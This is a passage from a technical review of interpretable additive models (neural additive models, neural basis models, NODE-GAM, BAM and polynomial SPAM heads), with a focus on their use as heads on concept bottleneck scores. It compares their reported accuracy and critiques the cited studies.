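The published accuracies come from ensembles. For each test set, the researchers trained 20 NAMs on different random splits of the remaining data and combined their predictions. Averaging the members' sums before applying the inverse link makes the ensemble itself a GAM, whose curves are the averages of the members' curves. The ensemble would lose this additive form if the probabilities were averaged instead.

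Agarwal and colleagues plot a model by drawing each ensemble member's centred curve as a thin, semi-transparent line on a pink background, which is darker where there are more data. The lines usually spread apart over the pale regions, a sign that the curve should not be interpreted there. Agreement between the lines is weaker evidence that the curve is right than it looks, because models of the same kind can all be wrong in the same place, as Lou, Caruana and Gehrke had found with splines.

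### Accuracy on tables

The main comparison used four datasets of raw features. XGBoost is a boosted-tree program that, like the unrestricted neural network, can use any interaction between features. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
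| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM, curves only | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

(Agarwal and colleagues describe their AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve. The values closely match what other papers report for the ordinary AUC on the same data, so the description is probably a slip.)

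Curves clearly beat straight lines on three of the four tasks. NAMs and EBMs each did better than the other on two tasks, by margins within the variation between test sets. The largest gap between a NAM and an unrestricted model is on house prices, where the NAM's error is 14% higher than the neural network's. At least part of that gap is due to location, because an additive model has one curve for latitude and one for longitude, so it can't single out a city.

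Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024) reached a similar result in a later and broader comparison, *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, which tested several additive models on 14 datasets of raw features. The EBM was more accurate than the NAM on eight datasets and less accurate on six, usually by very little, even though the EBM used its default settings and the NAM's were tuned. The paper's own model replaces each small network with 100 fixed cosine waves and learns only how much of each wave to use. It has about a sixtieth of the NAM's parameters and a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. It beat the NAM on seven of the eight tasks scored by AUC, which suggests that a curve in one variable doesn't need a deep network.

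### Several answers at once

A NAM can use the same small networks, or subnets, to predict several answers. Each input has several subnets, and each answer uses its own weighted sum of their outputs. The sum for each input and answer is still a single curve, so the reader never has to look at the subnets.

Sharing a NAM across tasks helps when data are scarce and the tasks are related. Agarwal and colleagues created six synthetic tasks that depended on two inputs in the same way and on a third in different ways. With 2,500 training cases, the average squared error was 1.083 for separate NAMs and 0.712 for the shared NAM. The shared NAM had lower error in 119 of 120 comparisons.

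The gain was much smaller on real data. The researchers trained models to predict who would reoffend, using records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had released for its investigation of COMPAS. In a NAM with a single answer, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. A user can set this curve to zero, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Agarwal and colleagues recommend leaving race in the data during training and removing its curve afterwards. If race is missing from the start, inputs correlated with it may take over its effect, which is then harder to see.

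They then treated men and women as two separate tasks. The AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.723 for women and from 0.735 to 0.737 for men, well within the variation between test sets. The curves changed more. Compared with men of the same race, the predicted risk was lower for Black women and higher for white and Hispanic women, and the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. These differences did not show up in the single-answer model because 81% of the defendants were men. Giving each sex its own curves amounts to adding a pair term between sex and every other input, so the model can include interactions with one chosen feature and still be drawn using only curves.

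With the same design, 200 bird species could share a few subnets per concept instead of needing 22,400 separate networks. Using one subnet per input requires the fewest parameters, but every class then gets the same curve for that input, stretched, shrunk or turned upside down. Radenovic and colleagues compared one subnet per input with five on a task with 54 raw features and seven types of forest. Using five raised accuracy only from 73.6% to 74.2% and required five times as many parameters.

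### What gradient descent makes possible

In the COVID-19 study, Agarwal and colleagues used a NAM as part of a larger model to estimate how much each treatment would help a given patient. The NAM took the patient's data and produced the parameters of a second model, which predicted the risk of death given the treatments. Nobody can observe a treatment's benefit for a single patient, so they could not train the NAM on it directly. Instead, they trained its curves by passing the error in predicted deaths back through the second model.

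The data covered more than 3,000 patients. In the curves, anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen appeared to help less as a blood marker of inflammation rose, while glucocorticoids appeared to help slightly more. This fits medical expectations, but the researchers warn that NAMs are not causal models. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the curves could reflect the severity of the illness rather than an effect of the drug.

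The same mechanism allows an encoder and a head to learn together. For a yes-or-no answer y and a predicted probability p, the signal that reaches concept score ck from the error on the answer is

(p − y) · fk′(ck)

where fk′ is the slope of the curve. With a linear head the slope is the weight wk. With boosted trees it is zero almost everywhere, so the encoder would learn nothing from the answers. A NAM has a usable slope, and it runs in the same software as the encoder. Capped ExUs would bring back some of the difficulty, as their steps are either flat or very steep, so ordinary ReLUs are probably the safer choice for joint training.

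Splines have slopes too, as do the cosine curves of Zhang, Barr and Paisley, so Agarwal and colleagues go too far in calling NAMs the only nonlinear GAM suitable for the COVID-19 design. NAMs are also not always fast. On a lending dataset with five inputs, Zhang, Barr and Paisley measured 5.5 seconds per pass through the data for a NAM on a graphics processor and 0.05 seconds for an EBM, though a pass involves different work in each.

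None of the original experiments used concept scores. As future work, Agarwal and colleagues proposed applying NAMs to features learned from images, and they noted that a GAM is interpretable only if its inputs are.

### Adding pairs

Agarwal and colleagues left out interactions to keep their paper simple. The obvious extension, NA2M, adds a small network for each pair of inputs. K inputs then need K(K + 1)/2 networks in total, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the 112 bird attributes, 6,328 networks of the standard size would have about 41 million parameters to fit to 5,994 photographs.

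Radenovic and colleagues built this model and tested it on raw features. On California house prices, with eight inputs, adding pairs reduced the error from 0.572 to 0.492, the same as an EBM with pairs and slightly better than an unrestricted network. On the forest data, pairs raised accuracy from 73.6% to 88.7%, compared with 96.9% for the unrestricted network. On a credit dataset, they did not change performance. Pairs also increased the model's size, from 262,000 parameters to 5.3 million with 39 inputs, and from 2.3 million to 320 million with 278 concept scores and 1,486 bird species.

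Some researchers have relaxed additivity further. *Higher-Order Neural Additive Models* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2025) allows interactions among any number of inputs. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) lets an input's contribution vary with the context, with a penalty that controls how far it may depart from a single curve. But for a model that people are meant to read, keeping the number of terms down is a more pressing problem.

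### Choosing terms during training

NODE-GAM, a model by Chang and colleagues, chooses its pairs of inputs during training, whereas GA2M ranks them with FAST in a separate step. NODE-GAM uses decision trees with softened cuts, so that a small change in an input or a threshold produces a small change in the output and gradient descent can train the whole model.

Each tree must end up using only one input, but it starts with a weighted average of all of them. A function called entmax computes the weights, which add up to 1 and, unlike those of the more common softmax, can be exactly zero. Over the first 4,000 training steps, a "temperature" setting falls towards zero and pushes the weights apart, until one input has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. In the version with pairs, this selection happens twice per tree.

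The trees are stacked in layers, and later trees also receive the outputs of earlier ones. These connections could introduce unwanted interactions, so a gate multiplies each connection by a measure of how closely the two trees' choices of input match. By the end of training, the gate is 1 if both trees use the same input, or the same pair, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore starts out unrestricted and becomes additive during training. Chang and colleagues purify the pair terms before plotting them.

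On eight medium-sized datasets of raw features, NODE-GAM was about as accurate as the EBM, both with and without pairs. On datasets with more than 500,000 cases, its error was on average 0.5% lower than the EBM's with curves only and 3.6% lower with pairs. The largest difference, 7.3%, was on Higgs, a particle physics dataset. But the researchers appear to have limited the EBM to 64 pairs on these large datasets, and Higgs has 378 possible pairs, so the limit may account for part of the gap. A single NODE-GAM also matched an ensemble of NAMs on the three datasets where Chang and colleagues compared them.

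Training by gradient descent also let NODE-GAM learn from unlabelled cases. The model first learned to fill in inputs that the researchers had hidden, then learned the task from a small number of labels. This improved results on all but one of the datasets, by up to 6%. The same method could be useful for concept bottlenecks, where an encoder can score any number of unlabelled images, but Chang and colleagues only tried it on raw features.

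Their bicycle-rental data show how a missing interaction can distort a curve. Without pairs, all the models had an error of about 100 rentals per hour, and their curves showed rentals increasing as the temperature fell below about 11 °C. With pairs, the error halved and the increase disappeared. The strongest pair was the hour and whether it was a working day, since commuters ride at nine and five and everyone else rides in the middle of the day. All the models without pairs showed the same implausible increase, so comparing them would not have exposed the distortion.

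### Fewer networks, simpler shapes

Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, combine NODE-GAM's way of choosing inputs with the networks of a NAM. The user decides in advance how many one-input and two-input networks to have, and each network picks its inputs during training. (Xu, Bu and colleagues, in *Sparse Neural Additive Model*, take a different route and penalize each network's weights as a group, which can remove whole inputs.)

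A full NA2M with 500 inputs has 850 million parameters, while a version with 500 curves and 500 selected pairs has 7.5 million. Kishimoto and colleagues tested their models on six classification tasks with 561 to 5,000 raw features each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the number of features in brackets.

| | Phone sensors (561) | Spoken letters (617) | Clothing images (784) | Epsilon (2,000) | Guillermo (4,296) | Digits 4 and 9 (5,000) |
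|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.2 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 | 72.0 | 97.9 |
| EBM, curves only | 98.4 | 94.9 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 74.4 | 95.8 |
| NAM, all inputs | 98.5 | 95.3 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 97.2 |
| 50 curves, 50 pairs | 98.6 | 94.7 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 79.1 | 96.7 |
| 500 curves, 500 pairs | 99.0 | 96.5 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| XGBoost | 99.1 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 97.1 |

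The larger selection beat the full NAM on four tasks and the curves-only EBM on all six. The smaller selection is more interesting because people are unlikely to read a thousand graphs. On every task, with only 100 terms, it came within two percentage points of a NAM with hundreds or thousands of curves, and it beat that NAM on Guillermo. Logistic regression was the most accurate model on two of the tasks, so the curves did not improve accuracy there.

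Choosing inputs during training also worked better than choosing them beforehand. Kishimoto and colleagues found that a NAM reached 57% with the 50 pixels that were individually most informative about the clothing images, and 82% with 50 pixels selected during training. Individually informative pixels are often neighbours that carry the same information, and the same could happen with a long list of overlapping concepts. The researchers say their method loses its advantage below 100 inputs. The 112 bird attributes are barely above that threshold, and the ten knee concepts are far below it.

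Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects to the curves themselves. The graphs from an EBM or NODE-GAM can be so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. A bivariate additive model, or BAM, therefore restricts every term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs:

f = a · exp(−r² / 2)

Here a is the height, which can be negative, and r is the distance from the centre of the hill, measured after rotating the axes and stretching them by different amounts on each side. Eight numbers describe each term: its height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. The standard model has 15 terms, and entmax with a falling temperature selects the inputs for each, as in NODE-GAM. If it selects the same input twice for a term, that term becomes a curve. The result depends heavily on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the one that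 fits the training data best.

| | Linear | EBM, curves only | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

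Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs, which is a little generous. BAM was far better than the curves-only EBM on bicycle rentals, where interactions matter most, and slightly better on the Titanic data, but worse on the other four datasets. On diabetes it did no better than logistic regression. Koike did not test a NAM. On house prices, Agarwal and colleagues' NAM had an error of 0.562, slightly lower than BAM's 0.589, and linear regression had an error of 0.728 in both studies. On bicycle rentals, Zhang, Barr and Paisley report an error of 99.6 for a NAM, far higher than BAM's 66.0.

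A hill in one corner of the plane is a natural way to express "striped wings and a red breast", so BAM might suit concept scores, but the evidence so far comes only from raw features. Koike does not purify BAM's terms, so a single term can mix individual effects with interactions. In a three-term model of the Titanic data, for example, one hill raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. That hill combines the effect of being a woman, the effect of travelling first class, and any interaction between the two.

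## Additive curves on concept scores, from 2022

Nearly all the results so far come from tables of raw features. In 2022, Radenovic and colleagues at Meta put additive heads on concept scores for photographs of birds and household objects. They compared linear, additive, pairwise and unrestricted heads on the same scores, which gives unusually direct evidence of what curves add to a concept bottleneck.

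### One network for all the curves

A NAM needs a separate network for every input. The neural basis model, or NBM, has a single network that all the inputs share. It takes one number and returns 100, which are the values of the basis functions h1 to h100. Each concept's curve is a weighted sum of these functions:

fi(ci) = ai1·h1(ci) + ai2·h2(ci) + ... + ai100·h100(ci)

To find the height of the curve for "striped wings" at a score of 0.7, the model runs 0.7 through the network, multiplies each of the 100 outputs by its coefficient for striped wings, and adds the products. For "red breast" at 0.7, the outputs are the same but the coefficients differ. A Fourier series similarly builds complicated waves from simple ones, but its simple waves are fixed, whereas the NBM learns its basis functions during training.

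Radenovic and colleagues expected a small set of basis functions to be enough because inputs in large datasets tend to be correlated. They also argue mathematically that, under certain regularity conditions, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In their tests, which included bird data, the exact number of basis functions made little difference.

Sharing saves parameters once there are more than about ten inputs. A standard NAM spends 6,402 parameters on each input. The NBM's network is larger, with 62,820 parameters, but each input then adds only 101. For D inputs and a single answer, the ratio of NAM to NBM parameters is

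6,402·D / (62,820 + 101·D)

This is about 1 for ten inputs, 9 for 100 and 20 for 278.

When there are several possible answers, all of them use the same curve for a concept, and each answer l multiplies it by its own weight:

sum for answer l = bl + w1l·f1(c1) + ... + wKl·fK(cK)

With 278 concepts and 200 species, the model has 278 curves and 55,600 weights. The weights limit how much smaller the NBM is than the NAM. With 1,486 species, they make up about four fifths of the NBM's 0.5 million parameters, and the NAM is only about five times larger.

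The NAMs in the bird experiments shared curves in the same way. Both models in effect transform each concept score once and then apply a linear head, so a concept's curves for different species can differ only in size and sign.

### From photographs to 278 scores

The first bird dataset was CUB, the 200-species collection that Koh and colleagues had used. The encoder works in three steps:

1. It resizes the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and runs it through ResNet-50, a standard image network, stopping at the last pooling layer. This gives a 14-by-14 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.
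2. At every position, it applies a linear classifier for each combination of a part and an attribute, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak. The researchers trained these classifiers at points where annotators had marked the parts of the bird.
3. For each combination, it keeps the highest score found anywhere on the grid.

Each photograph received 278 concept scores. The heads trained on these precomputed scores, so the experiment did not use a NAM's ability to train together with its encoder.

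The second dataset, iNaturalist Birds, has 1,486 species and more difficult scenes. Nobody had marked the parts of these birds, so the researchers reused the classifiers they had trained on CUB.

The third dataset, Common Objects, is a private collection of Instagram images. The task is to detect 114 kinds of household object, and each case is a box drawn around part of an image. The 2,618 concept scores describe combinations of parts and attributes, and about 97% of these concepts are absent for any given object. The NBM handles this with little computation, because it can compute the basis functions for one absent concept and reuse the results for all the other absent concepts.

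### What the curves added

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the birds and mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, for the objects. Higher is better for both. NA2M and NB2M are the versions that include pairs of concepts.

| | CUB | iNaturalist Birds | Common Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.51 | 39.32 | 19.17 |
| NAM | 76.32 | 41.94 | 20.56 |
| NBM | 76.83 | 42.27 | 21.68 |
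| NA2M | 77.13 | 45.91 | – |
| NB2M | 77.70 | 46.84 | 23.78 |
| Unrestricted network | 76.84 | 45.84 | 23.76 |

On CUB, the NBM's curves scored 2.3 points higher than a linear head and matched the unrestricted network. They closed a little under half of the gap between the linear head and the network on iNaturalist Birds, and a little over half on Common Objects. Adding terms for pairs of concepts closed the rest of the gap on both datasets.

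The tie on CUB is weak evidence that bird concepts don't interact. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, very few for an unrestricted network to learn interactions from. XGBoost, which can also use any interaction, reached 71.86%, less than the linear head. iNaturalist Birds has about 280 photographs per species, and there the network did better than the curves.

The pairwise models were the most accurate but are far too large to read. The 278 concepts form 38,503 pairs, and NB2M includes all of them. It gives each pair a weighted sum of 200 shared two-input functions, which brings the total to 66 million parameters on iNaturalist Birds, about a fifth of what NA2M needs. (The same group also tested polynomial heads, called SPAM, on these data.)

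The gains over the linear head may be slightly overstated. The bird datasets had no separate test photographs, so the researchers appear to have tuned each model on the same photographs they used to score it. They tuned five settings for the NBM but only two for the linear head.

### Agreement between training runs

A reader can't put much trust in any one curve if retraining the model produces different ones. Radenovic and colleagues tested this by training 100 NAMs and 100 NBMs on the raw features of the California housing data, changing only the random starting point between runs. The standard deviation of a curve's height across runs, averaged over the features, was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for NBMs. The NAM figure is larger than the model's typical prediction error of 0.57, which is possible because the curves differ most where there are few data.

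The NBM's runs agree better in these regions because all the inputs help to shape the basis functions. But where an input has little or no data, its curve depends largely on how those functions fit the other inputs, so the runs can agree on a curve that is wrong.

No comparable measurement exists for concept scores. The researchers plotted curves from 20 NBMs for six of the CUB species and judged by eye that the curves did not differ much.

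### Why yes-or-no concepts gain nothing

A NAM, an NBM or a boosted-tree GAM fitted to yes-or-no concepts is a linear head, however large its networks are, because a straight line can match any curve at two points. A pair term for two such concepts adds only one coefficient, for the product c1·c2, because its heatmap has four cells, and a constant and two weights already account for three of the four numbers.

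A curve over a concept with m possible values has m − 2 more free parameters than a straight line. In the knee data, a radiologist's rating from 0 to 3 has four possible values, so its curve has two extra parameters.

Encoders usually produce graded scores even for yes-or-no concepts, and these scores contain useful information. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) rounded the predicted scores to 0 or 1, and the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model on CUB fell substantially. The lost information could include leakage as well as real differences in how visible a concept was.

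A graded score can measure an amount, such as how spiky a growth is, or the encoder's confidence that something is present. The two kinds call for different expectations about curves. If p is the correct probability that a concept is present, and the score reveals nothing else about the answer, then

E[y] = (1 − p)·E[y if absent] + p·E[y if present]

This is a straight line in p, so a numeric answer with no link function needs no curve. The relationship bends if there is a logit link or if the encoder is overconfident, so a curve over a confidence score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept itself has a threshold.

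### Lung nodules rated by radiologists

Medical ratings measure amounts, so they are natural inputs for curves. Dumaev, Molodyakov and Utkin (2024), in *Concept-based Explainable Malignancy Scoring on Pulmonary Nodules in CT Images*, put an additive head on a model that assesses lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Up to four radiologists had rated each of 2,651 nodules from 1 to 5 on six properties, including texture and spiculation (spiky edges), and had assigned it to categories for calcification and internal structure.

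The researchers averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A three-dimensional image network predicts the eight concepts, and small networks turn each concept into a contribution to a malignancy score. All the parts train together. With the best of three encoders, the average error on the six rated concepts ranged from 0.09 for texture to 0.16 for subtlety, which measures how hard the nodule is to see. One step on the radiologists' original scale equals 0.25 after rescaling.

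In the fitted curves, more spiculation and the absence of calcification raise the malignancy score, while a solid texture lowers it. All three effects agree with clinical experience. But a linear head could show the same directions, and Dumaev and colleagues did not compare their model with one, so the study doesn't establish that the curves improved anything.

The malignancy score is an average of radiologists' ratings, not a biopsy result, so the curves describe how one set of judgements relates to another. The nodules came from 875 patients. The researchers made sure that no nodule was in both the training and test data, but nodules from the same patient could be in both, which may have inflated the results.

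### Phrases in students' answers

*Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (Condor and Pardos, 2024) uses a NAM to grade short written answers. One question asks students how the pitch of a tapped glass of water compares with that of an empty glass, and why. Experts had graded 1,313 answers from 1 to 5.

The concepts, taken from the marking guide, are 34 phrases (such as "water is more dense") and 28 single words. A language model converts each phrase, and every run of one to five words in the student's answer, into a vector. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity between the phrase and any run, just as the bird encoder takes the best match anywhere on the grid.

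The table shows agreement with the human graders, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeBERTa is a language model that learns from the whole answer and does not use concept scores.

| | Pitch question | Five other science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.693 | 0.634 |
| NAM | 0.717 | 0.647 |
| DeBERTa | 0.748 | 0.718 |

The NAM and the logistic regression use the same scores, so the difference between them comes from replacing lines with curves. This difference is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. Condor and Pardos report one-sided p-values of 0.04 for the pitch question and 0.08 for the others. A two-sided test would double these values, putting both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

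The researchers attribute the curves' sharp jumps to the ExU units and suspect that the true relationships are smoother. One of the most important concepts is the word "higher", which makes the top grade more likely. But the marking guide includes both the correct phrase "pitch is higher in air" and the incorrect phrase "pitch higher in full glass", and a curve over "higher" alone cannot separate the two.

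### Phrases compared with images

CLIP is a pair of networks that convert images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so the cosine similarity between a photograph and a phrase can serve as a concept score without any annotation. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, fitted additive heads to such scores. For each class, the method

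1. rescales every concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 on the training images;
2. fits boosted trees with XGBoost to separate the class from all the others;
3. splits the trees' output into curves with a version of functional ANOVA for correlated inputs;
4. keeps the concepts whose curves vary most, and refits the model to those alone, forcing any nearly monotone curve to be fully monotone.

Each class has its own curves, unlike in the NBM. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with that of a sparse linear head when each class uses an average of three or ten concepts.

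| Dataset (classes) | Linear, 3 | Curves, 3 | Linear, 10 | Curves, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (2) | 54.2 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| xView, aerial objects (3) | 68.9 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (10) | 92.3 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images (10) | 74.2 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| RESISC, satellite images (45) | 67.3 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs (100) | 64.2 | 66.1 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
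| CUB (200) | 29.4 | 31.8 | 64.5 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet, photographs (1,000) | 27.5 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

Curves were better on every dataset with three concepts per class, often by a wide margin. With ten, they were clearly better only on Waterbirds and ImageNet, and slightly worse on four of the others.

An artificial example from Bénard and colleagues helps explain this. The answer is flat while the first concept's score is below 0.5, then rises steadily. A second concept has no influence of its own, but its score falls to zero as the first score rises to 0.5, and remains zero after that. A straight line through the first score explains 80% of the variance in the answer. A linear head with both scores explains 94%, because the second score lets it fit the bend. Curves explain 99%, and the second concept's curve is almost flat. So a linear head can make up for its straight lines by using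 extra concepts, if it is allowed enough of them.

The comparison at three concepts may still be unfair to the linear head. The penalty that makes it sparse also shrinks the weights it keeps. The researchers refit the curves, but they describe no refit of the linear head without the penalty.

The fitted curves often stay level, change sharply around some score and then level off. This is the best evidence so far that concept scores produce the same thresholds and saturation seen with raw features. However, boosted trees favour steps, and their curves always level off beyond the last cut.

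On CUB, the only dataset both teams used, curves helped the NBM but lowered the score of Bénard and colleagues' model by about two points with ten concepts. The teams used different concepts and encoders, which may partly explain the different results. Another likely reason is that the NBM uses photographs of all 200 species to shape each curve, while Bénard and colleagues fit separate curves for each species, with about 30 photographs of it.

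The researchers also tried the EBM in place of their own method. It was slightly more accurate on Waterbirds and xView but reached only 23% on RESISC and 16% on CUB with ten concepts. Those low scores are weak evidence about its curves, because the researchers cut the number of boosting rounds from 50,000 to 1,000 and raised the learning rate to compensate. They did this because fitting the 2,250 RESISC concepts with default settings would have taken an estimated 200 hours.

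In another test, the heads had to reproduce the numeric outputs of an existing object detector on xView. Curves still clearly outperformed the linear head even with ten concepts, explaining 73% to 80% of the variance in the detector's outputs, compared with 61% to 66% for the linear head.

### Most heads are still linear

Additive heads on concept scores remain rare. Bénard and colleagues list 14 concept bottlenecks built on networks like CLIP, and 11 have linear heads. These 11 include both models that take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature's strength varies by degree, so curves could be useful there. Barbiero also places sparse autoencoders among the methods with linear heads, and shows a linear final layer in Steerling-8B, a language model designed around concepts.

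Additive curves could also be fitted to ratings by language models. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model generates readable features from text, such as product reviews, and a second model makes predictions from them. The researchers then explain the second model with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Replacing the second model with an additive one could make SHAP unnecessary, but they did not fit one.

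*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses the accuracy of a linear head to measure how much information the concept scores contain about the species. The NBM results suggest that this is an underestimate, since curves were two points more accurate than a linear head on similar scores.

### When the concepts drop out of the calculation

A linear encoder computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the numbers in z, the vector that the image network produces. A linear head on these scores is therefore equivalent to a single linear classifier of z. If there are as many independent scores as z has dimensions, the head can reproduce any linear classifier of z. With fewer concepts, it can reproduce only some of them.

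In March 2026, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* showed that linear models could reach more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes even when their "concepts" were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "yeoxs". As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a hidden layer of ReLUs to the encoder. With this layer, accuracy dropped by about 25 points when the concepts were irrelevant. With relevant concepts it was 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier applied directly to z. Training the head to imitate that classifier raised the 82.3% to 85.5%.

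The last layer of this encoder and the head are both still linear, so they combine into a single linear map. The protection probably comes from the hidden layer. It is trained only to predict the concepts, so if they are meaningless, training does little to make it preserve the information that identifies the object.

Curves in the head also prevent the whole model from reducing to one linear classifier, but they do not make it depend on meaningful concepts. Because a curve can be a straight line, an additive head with enough random strings as concepts could match the linear classifier exactly, then improve on it by using nonlinear curves. A neural network with one hidden layer also computes a sum of curves over weighted sums of z, so the concepts would merely be hidden units.

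Using few concepts is a better safeguard. The scores in Bénard and colleagues' models are linear in CLIP's normalised image vector, so the curves are the only nonlinear step. But a class that uses ten concepts can use only ten directions in a 768-dimensional space, and ten random strings would be unlikely to supply the right ones. Radenovic and colleagues' bird encoder avoids the collapse even with a linear head, because taking the highest score on the grid is nonlinear.

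## Polynomial heads that multiply concepts, 2022 to 2024

On the harder bird photographs, Radenovic and colleagues needed terms for pairs of concepts to match an unrestricted network, and those terms took 66 million parameters. The same three researchers proposed a much smaller way to add pairs in the same year. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, give up flexible heatmaps and simply multiply the concept scores. Their scalable polynomial additive model, or SPAM, computes

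b + Σ wi·ci + Σ wij·ci·cj + ...

The second sum runs over pairs of concepts. A model of order 2 stops there, while higher-order models add sums over triples and so on. Each pair gets a single number, which is easier to read than a heatmap, but there are still too many numbers. The 278 bird concepts form 38,503 pairs, so 200 species would need 7.7 million pair weights. Zhang, Martinelli and John note that the number of terms grows exponentially with the order, which is why additive models commonly stop at pairs.

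### Storing the weights as squares

SPAM never stores the pair weights themselves. It learns r weighted sums of the concept scores, squares each one, and adds the squares with weights λ1 to λr:

Σ λk·(uk1·c1 + uk2·c2 + ... + ukK·cK)²

Multiplying out the squares gives each pair of concepts i and j the weight 2·Σ λk·uki·ukj. Cubes give weights to triples in the same way. This is a low-rank decomposition, and its rank is the number of squares.

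A single product takes two squares, because

c1·c2 = (c1 + c2)²/4 − (c1 − c2)²/4

That saves nothing for one pair. But suppose a species usually has some wing marking and some warm breast colour. If c1 is the sum of ten wing concepts and c2 is the sum of ten breast concepts, the same two squares give weights to 100 pairs. The method therefore works well if the pairs follow a few broad patterns, and poorly if each pair has its own unrelated weight.

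When there are many possible answers, they share the weighted sums, and each has its own λs. With 278 concepts, 200 species and 800 squares, the head has about 438,000 parameters.

"Low-rank" describes some of these models only loosely. The pair weights for one species form a table with 278 rows and 278 columns, which can always be written with at most 278 squares. Using 800 therefore doesn't limit any single species, and only requires the 200 tables to be mixtures of the same 800 squares. The California house price settings in the researchers' published code, Facebook Research's *nbm spam*, are an even clearer case. The data have eight raw features, and the order-2 model uses 400 squares, or 3,600 parameters, to represent a table that 36 numbers would determine.

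The saving matters when there are many inputs. The 20 Newsgroups dataset has 146,016 raw features, one for each word, which form about 10.7 billion pairs. SPAM models these pairs with 200 squares. It classified 84.7% of the messages correctly, compared with 82.4% for a linear model and 84.9% for an unrestricted network.

### What the square roots do

Concept scores between 0 and 1 shrink when multiplied. For example, 0.5 times 0.6 is 0.3. Dubey and colleagues therefore take the square root of every score before forming pairs, so a pair contributes wij·√(ci·cj), which in this example is 0.55 times the weight. For triples they take cube roots. They call this geometric rescaling, and the model that uses it is the linear SPAM.

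The rescaling makes self-terms, which pair a concept with itself, redundant. In an ordinary polynomial, the self-term ci² allows a single concept to have a curved effect. After rescaling, it becomes √(ci·ci), which is ci. The model then has two linear terms for the same concept, and only their sum affects the prediction. The researchers' explanation formula does not exclude self-terms, so one concept could appear twice in a list of contributions, even with opposite signs.

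With all the other scores held fixed, the effect of concept i in an order-2 linear SPAM has the form

α·ci + β·√ci

where β depends on the other scores and is zero if they are all zero. This curve can level off, or rise and then fall. It can't stay flat near zero and then rise, so it can't represent a threshold. Any bend comes entirely from the products with other concepts.

Higher orders do not fix this, because every term of every order doubles when all the scores double. The sum therefore changes linearly when all the scores are scaled together, and a model with a single concept is a straight line whatever its order. Dubey and colleagues prove that ordinary polynomials can approximate any continuous function, but the proof does not carry over to the rescaled ones.

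Square roots also magnify small scores. If one concept has a score of 1 and the other rises from 0 to 0.01, their product term rises to a tenth of its maximum. Most bird concepts are absent from any given photograph, so noise in scores near zero could matter more in this head than in a linear one. The rescaling has no effect if the scores are exactly 0 or 1.

### Multiplying curves instead of scores

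The neural SPAM replaces the square roots with learned curves. It contains one NAM for the single-concept terms and a separate NAM for the pairs, whose contribution is

wij·gi(ci)·gj(cj)

Here gi is the curve applied to concept i in all of its pairs. The self-term is now wii·gi(ci)², whose shape depends on gi, so the model can represent thresholds again.

These pair terms are still more restricted than those of GA2M. Each contribution is a product, so every row of its heatmap has the same shape, only stretched, shrunk or turned upside down. A product can represent "striped wings matter more when the breast is red", but not a narrow ridge where two scores are equal, such as a rule that the breast and belly should be equally dark. GA2M can represent that ridge because each cell of its heatmap can take any value.

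Facebook Research's code can also put the polynomial on top of the neural basis model's curves, but it includes only an untuned example of this combination.

### Products compared with curves

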